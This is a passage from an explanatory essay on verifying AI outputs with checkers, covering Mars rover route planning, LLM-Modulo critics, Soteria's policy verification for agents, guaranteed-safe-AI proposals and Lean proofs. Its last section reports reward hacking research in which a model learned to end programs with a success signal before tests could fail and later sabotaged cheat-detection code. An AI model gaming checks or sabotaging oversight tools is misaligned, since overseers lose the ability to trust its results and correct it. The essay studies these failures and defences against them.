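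Chiu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict wheel slip from images, using data from 45 kilometers of Perseverance's driving. Given one good location and one bad one, it ranks them correctly about 87 percent of the time. The network could warn the rover before its wheels reached loose sand, but it would also make the check depend on another program that is very hard to verify. Engineers could limit the harm by letting the network add hazards to the map but never remove them. In their test on Earth, Chiu and colleagues instead averaged the network's score with the scores for roughness and tilt, so a prediction that wrongly rated the ground as safe might offset a real warning.

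JPL could try Claude easily because most of these checks already existed. The mission runs the same simulation every day, and the navigation software also protects the rover from human mistakes. NASA reports that the rover's track on December 10 matched its planned route very closely. That is weak evidence about Claude itself, since a planner that got half of its routes wrong would still have a one-in-four chance of getting two right.

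The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. This depends on the review staying short, because a driver who had to study the terrain from scratch to approve each route would save little time. In October 2026, NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* still described planners on Earth as selecting the waypoints, so the method may not have become routine.

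### A language model proposes, and checkers reject

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a general method of this kind, arguing that language models could not plan reliably by themselves. In their tests, only about 12 percent of the plans from GPT-4, the best model, would run without errors and reach the goal.

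In one test, GPT-4 had to color the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same color. Asking it to check its own answers made the results worse, because it failed to recognize correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones.

In LLM-Modulo, a language model proposes a plan and separate programs called critics check it. "Hard" critics test whether the plan is correct, while "soft" critics, which may also be language models, assess matters such as style. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it. It is therefore as sound as those critics, but it can't find a plan that the model never proposes.

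With VAL as the critic, the success rate rose to 82 percent on a block-stacking problem within 15 rounds, and to 70 percent on a delivery problem. It reached only about 10 percent when the researchers disguised the names in the block-stacking problem.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on four kinds of scheduling, with up to ten rounds per request. The table shows the share of requests that each of two models solved alone and with critics.

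| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel plans | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips between cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings with friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Shared calendars | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

Extra attempts helped less than simple arithmetic would suggest. If GPT-4o had an independent 8.3 percent chance of writing a correct travel plan each time, ten attempts would succeed for

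1 − (1 − 0.083)¹⁰ ≈ 0.58

or 58 percent of requests, even without useful feedback. The actual figure was under 24 percent. Some requests were much harder than others, and a model that fails one in a certain way tends to fail it again.

Gundawar and colleagues say that every plan the system returned is guaranteed to be correct. But the critics that checked the plans used the benchmark's own scoring code, so a mistake in that code would have affected both the system's checks and the researchers' measurements. The figures are good evidence that feedback from a checker helps, but they can't show whether the checker was right.

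Language models have since become much better planners, and the claim that they can't plan no longer holds. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems and discarded any plan that VAL rejected. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without any feedback. The best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5, an older model, solved none. Gemini still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced with a random string.

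Gemini's plans still need a checker because nothing in its method guarantees that they are valid, and it produced no valid plan for 115 of the problems. It also did worse on the problems most like a spacecraft's, solving 16 of 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the conventional planner LAMA solved 34. Conventional planners ran on one processor core, often for only seconds, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialized chips. Models like these can write plans on Earth but could not run on Perseverance's computer.

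### What the checker actually reads

Many critics can read only a formal language, so LLM-Modulo may use a language model to translate each plan for them. The critics then approve the translation, which may differ from the plan. Engineers can remove this risk by having the system execute the translation instead of the original plan, so that a translation error cannot let an unsafe step bypass the critics.

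Many tasks have no suitable checker. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) makes this objection to LLM-Modulo, pointing out that requests about human emotions or ethics may have no formal definition of a correct answer. Even when a checker exists, it can enforce only the constraints that its language can express.

One reply is to use a second language model as the judge. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work in which such a judge caught up to 90 percent of the cases it was meant to catch, with no false alarms. The survey also warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan may justify the plan when prompted to critique it. Such a judge can reduce errors, but it doesn't support the trusted-base argument for plan checkers, because it is as hard to verify as the planner.

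Another reply is to pick tasks with written rules. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, apply this to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling other programs, such as an airline's booking system. A language model first turns the airline's written policy into formal rules. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the rules and add any that are missing. One rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the passenger hasn't yet flown:

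∀*c* ∈ Cancel ∃*k* ∈ NoneFlown (*k* ≺ *c* ∧ *k*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *k*.result = true)

In words, before every cancellation *c* there must be a check *k* on the same reservation showing that no flight has been flown. The rule doesn't limit how old the check can be, so an agent could check in the morning and cancel in the evening without breaking the rule, even if the passenger had flown in between.

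Before the agent acts, it writes a plan that lists every branch it might take. Soteria turns the rules into conditions, and an automated program verifier checks them on all the branches. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan because the plan never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown. If the agent can't repair its plan within a set number of attempts, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified plan. A monitor also checks each call just before it happens. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look in the plan for another way to finish.

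Soteria therefore both looks ahead and checks each step, whereas the layers below CASPER on Earth Observing One mostly only checked each step. Across 207 tasks and four language models, agents using Soteria broke none of the formal rules, while under the best alternative method they complied at most 93 percent of the time. A working monitor should produce this result, since it blocks any call that would break a rule. The agents also finished 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternatives, which is more informative. A checker that only blocks actions can leave an agent stuck, but the verified plan gives it a way to continue.

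### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious version of the idea, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a spacecraft, these would correspond to the domain model, the safety constraints and the plan checker.

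The guarantee may be a probability. The verifier might show that, under the world model, the chance of an unacceptable result is at most *ε*. If there is also a chance *m* that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, then

P(unacceptable result) ≤ *ε* + *m*

When *m* is much larger than *ε*, improving the proof barely helps, as with the errors that a planner and its checker share.

For a rover's battery, engineers can reduce *m* by measuring the motors. A general-purpose AI system affects people, markets and other software, and nobody has a reliable mathematical model of all of these. The specification is just as hard to write. "Never let the charge fall below 60 watt-hours" fits on one line, but a rule against helping anybody build a dangerous weapon would need a definition of help.

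*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can enter anywhere from the first observation to the update after an action. Planning can make a small error matter more. Suppose a model is right about every slope near a rover except one, which it wrongly treats as firm. A planner looking for the shortest route will choose that slope whenever it offers a shortcut, so this one mistake will affect many routes.

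Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if its errors are on the safe side. Engineers could assume that driving draws anywhere from 50 to 80 watts, instead of exactly 60, and require a plan to be safe even in the worst case. This works only if the range is wide enough to include what really happens and narrow enough that some useful plans still pass. Engineers can probably find such a range for a battery, but it is much harder to see what the equivalent would be for the effects of a conversation.

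Research has advanced further on some parts than on others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites Dalrymple and colleagues and lists several directions, such as building large systems from small verified parts and developing world models with formal guarantees. It says these world models, including simplified versions of physical laws that are certain to cover the real behavior, remain challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents human-verifiable learned world models as a vision, but it points to early results, such as models whose error researchers can measure.

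A third direction is to have AI systems write what they have learned as ordinary programs, which engineers can then verify. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a physicist who could write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognize their mother's face. The programs would likewise lack some of the AI system's abilities.

Researchers are already trying this for planning. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes a program that must be correct for every problem of a given kind, along with a proof for the proof checker Lean. People supply the formal description of the domain. Engineers would check one planner written by the language model instead of thousands of its plans. They would then have a conventional planner with a soundness proof, and could leave the language model on Earth.

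### Proofs that nobody has to trust

Mathematics gives the best evidence that checking outputs can work. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that had been open for many years, and Lean has confirmed every step of some of these proofs. Like Isabelle, Lean uses a small core program to check each step, so the check works the same way whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a random search.

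The difference in size can be enormous. Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem itself fits on one:

∀*n* > 2 ∀*a*, *b*, *c* > 0 (*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*)

Here all the variables are whole numbers. A person has to read this line, confirm that it matches what Fermat meant, and look at the list of assumptions the proof uses, which Lean can print. The list matters because Lean lets users add their own assumptions and leave gaps in a proof, and it treats the missing steps as assumed.

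Mistakes in the statement can be harder to notice than mistakes in the proof. If somebody left out the condition that *a*, *b* and *c* are greater than 0, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The AI system would fail to prove it, and people would look for the reason. But if somebody accidentally wrote conditions that no numbers could meet, such as *n* > 2 and *n* < 2, the statement would be trivially true. The system would produce a short proof, and Lean would accept it.

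Lean's conventions can cause similar trouble, because a formula copied from a textbook can mean something slightly different in Lean. Its natural numbers have no negative values, so it calculates 3 − 5 as 0, and division by zero also gives 0.

Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes only basic arithmetic, but the statement of a modern theorem may rest on dozens of definitions. Any of them could be wrong, so a mathematician who knows the subject has to read them all, though that is still far less work than reading the proof.

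### When the comparison holds

Mathematics and spacecraft planning share four features that make checking outputs worthwhile:

1. Someone has written down what counts as acceptable.
2. The checker can inspect the whole output before it has any effect.
3. Checking takes much less work than finding the answer.
4. Something safe can happen if the checker says no.

A Lean proof meets all four conditions, since a rejected proof does no harm. The Mars drives met the last three, because the rover could have stayed where it was or followed a route from its human drivers. They met the first only in part, because the tilt limits were written down but the drivers' sense of which sand looked risky was not. The table applies the same conditions to other work that people give AI systems.

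| Condition | Code | Advice | Long-running agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written definition of acceptable | Partly, in tests or formal rules | Rarely | For some limits, such as spending |
| Output available before it acts | Yes | Yes | Usually one action at a time |
| Checking easier than finding | Often | Often not | For single actions, less so for their combined effect |
| Safe response to rejection | Keep the old version | Ask someone else | Depends on what the agent has already done |

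Code comes closest to the spacecraft case. Engineers can test a new program in isolation and keep using the old one if it fails. But a program is more like a planner than a plan, because it will later run on inputs that nobody has tried. Passing tests therefore gives the same limited evidence about AI-written code as it gave about the Remote Agent's planner. A proof can cover every input, but only for properties that someone has written down. Claude's proofs for open-source libraries do this within their stated limits.

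Advice often fails the first and third conditions. A travel plan is a favorable case, because a program can check the dates, prices and opening hours, though not whether the traveler will enjoy the trip. Someone who asks whether to have an operation usually can't check the answer without learning a lot of medicine. They can ask a doctor, but then the doctor does the work that the AI system was supposed to save. A second opinion from another model costs less, but if the two models learned from similar texts, they may make the same mistake.

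Agents that work for hours or days are even harder to check. An agent may not know its later steps until it sees the results of the earlier ones, so nobody can check the whole plan at the start. Checking each action separately misses harm that builds up. If an agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, it can make 50 acceptable purchases and spend $5,000. A checker that keeps a running total of spending will catch this, as a plan checker does with battery charge, but only if its designers thought to include one. Disclosures can add up too, and they are much harder to measure. An agent might reveal a company's plans in 20 emails that each look harmless.

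Some single actions are too broad to check. If an agent can write and run programs, the action "run this program" may include anything the computer can do. The checker must then analyze the program or confine it to part of the computer.

Rejecting an action is also less safe once an agent has begun carrying out a plan. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the monitor then blocks the replacement booking, the customer is left with no flight. Partly for this reason, He and colleagues designed Soteria to verify a plan before executing it. Their method suits airline bookings, where a company has a written policy and a fixed set of operations, but it would be much harder to use with an agent told to run a business.

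When a task meets only some of the conditions, engineers can change it until it meets them all. They can have the agent save its emails as drafts, make the new booking before canceling the old one, or work on a copy of the data. These changes make the agent somewhat slower and less convenient to use, much as the rover's margins reduced the science it could do.

### When a model learns from its checker

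A conventional planner doesn't change in response to what the checker accepts. Unless the planner and checker share an error, a bad plan gets through only when a fault in the planner happens to coincide with a gap in the checker. Language models can be different, because developers often train them on tasks with automatic checkers and reward whatever passes.

Suppose that, early in training, a model solves a hard task in 1 of every 100 attempts and passes by exploiting a gap in the checker in 1 of every 1,000. Then 1 in 11 rewarded attempts exploits the gap, and training strengthens both behaviors. If the model can't yet solve the task at all, every rewarded attempt exploits the gap. Training can therefore make the exploit the model's usual way of passing, even if the gap would rarely matter with a conventional planner.

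In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were open to those cheats. The model learned to use them, for example by ending the program with the signal for success before any test could fail. The training also affected other behavior. When the researchers asked the model to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time.

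The experiment shows that training will reinforce a cheat once the model has found one, and that the damage can spread beyond the original task. It doesn't show how often a model would discover cheats by itself, because the researchers had told the model about them in advance.

This affects LLM-Modulo because Kambhampati and colleagues suggest training the model on the plans that pass the checker. The model will learn from good plans if the checker is complete, but if the checker is missing a rule, the model may learn to break that rule whenever doing so makes a plan easier to find. With a proof checker such as Lean, the gaps are mostly in the statement being proved, while with a test suite or a language model acting as judge, they could be almost anywhere.

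Developers can keep a second checker that plays no part in training, written by people who haven't seen the first, much as Earth Observing One's team did with its safety monitor. If the model's outputs pass the first checker much more often than the second, the model has probably learned to exploit a gap in the first. The developers then have to avoid training the model on the second checker's results, because that would teach it to exploit the second checker's gaps too.
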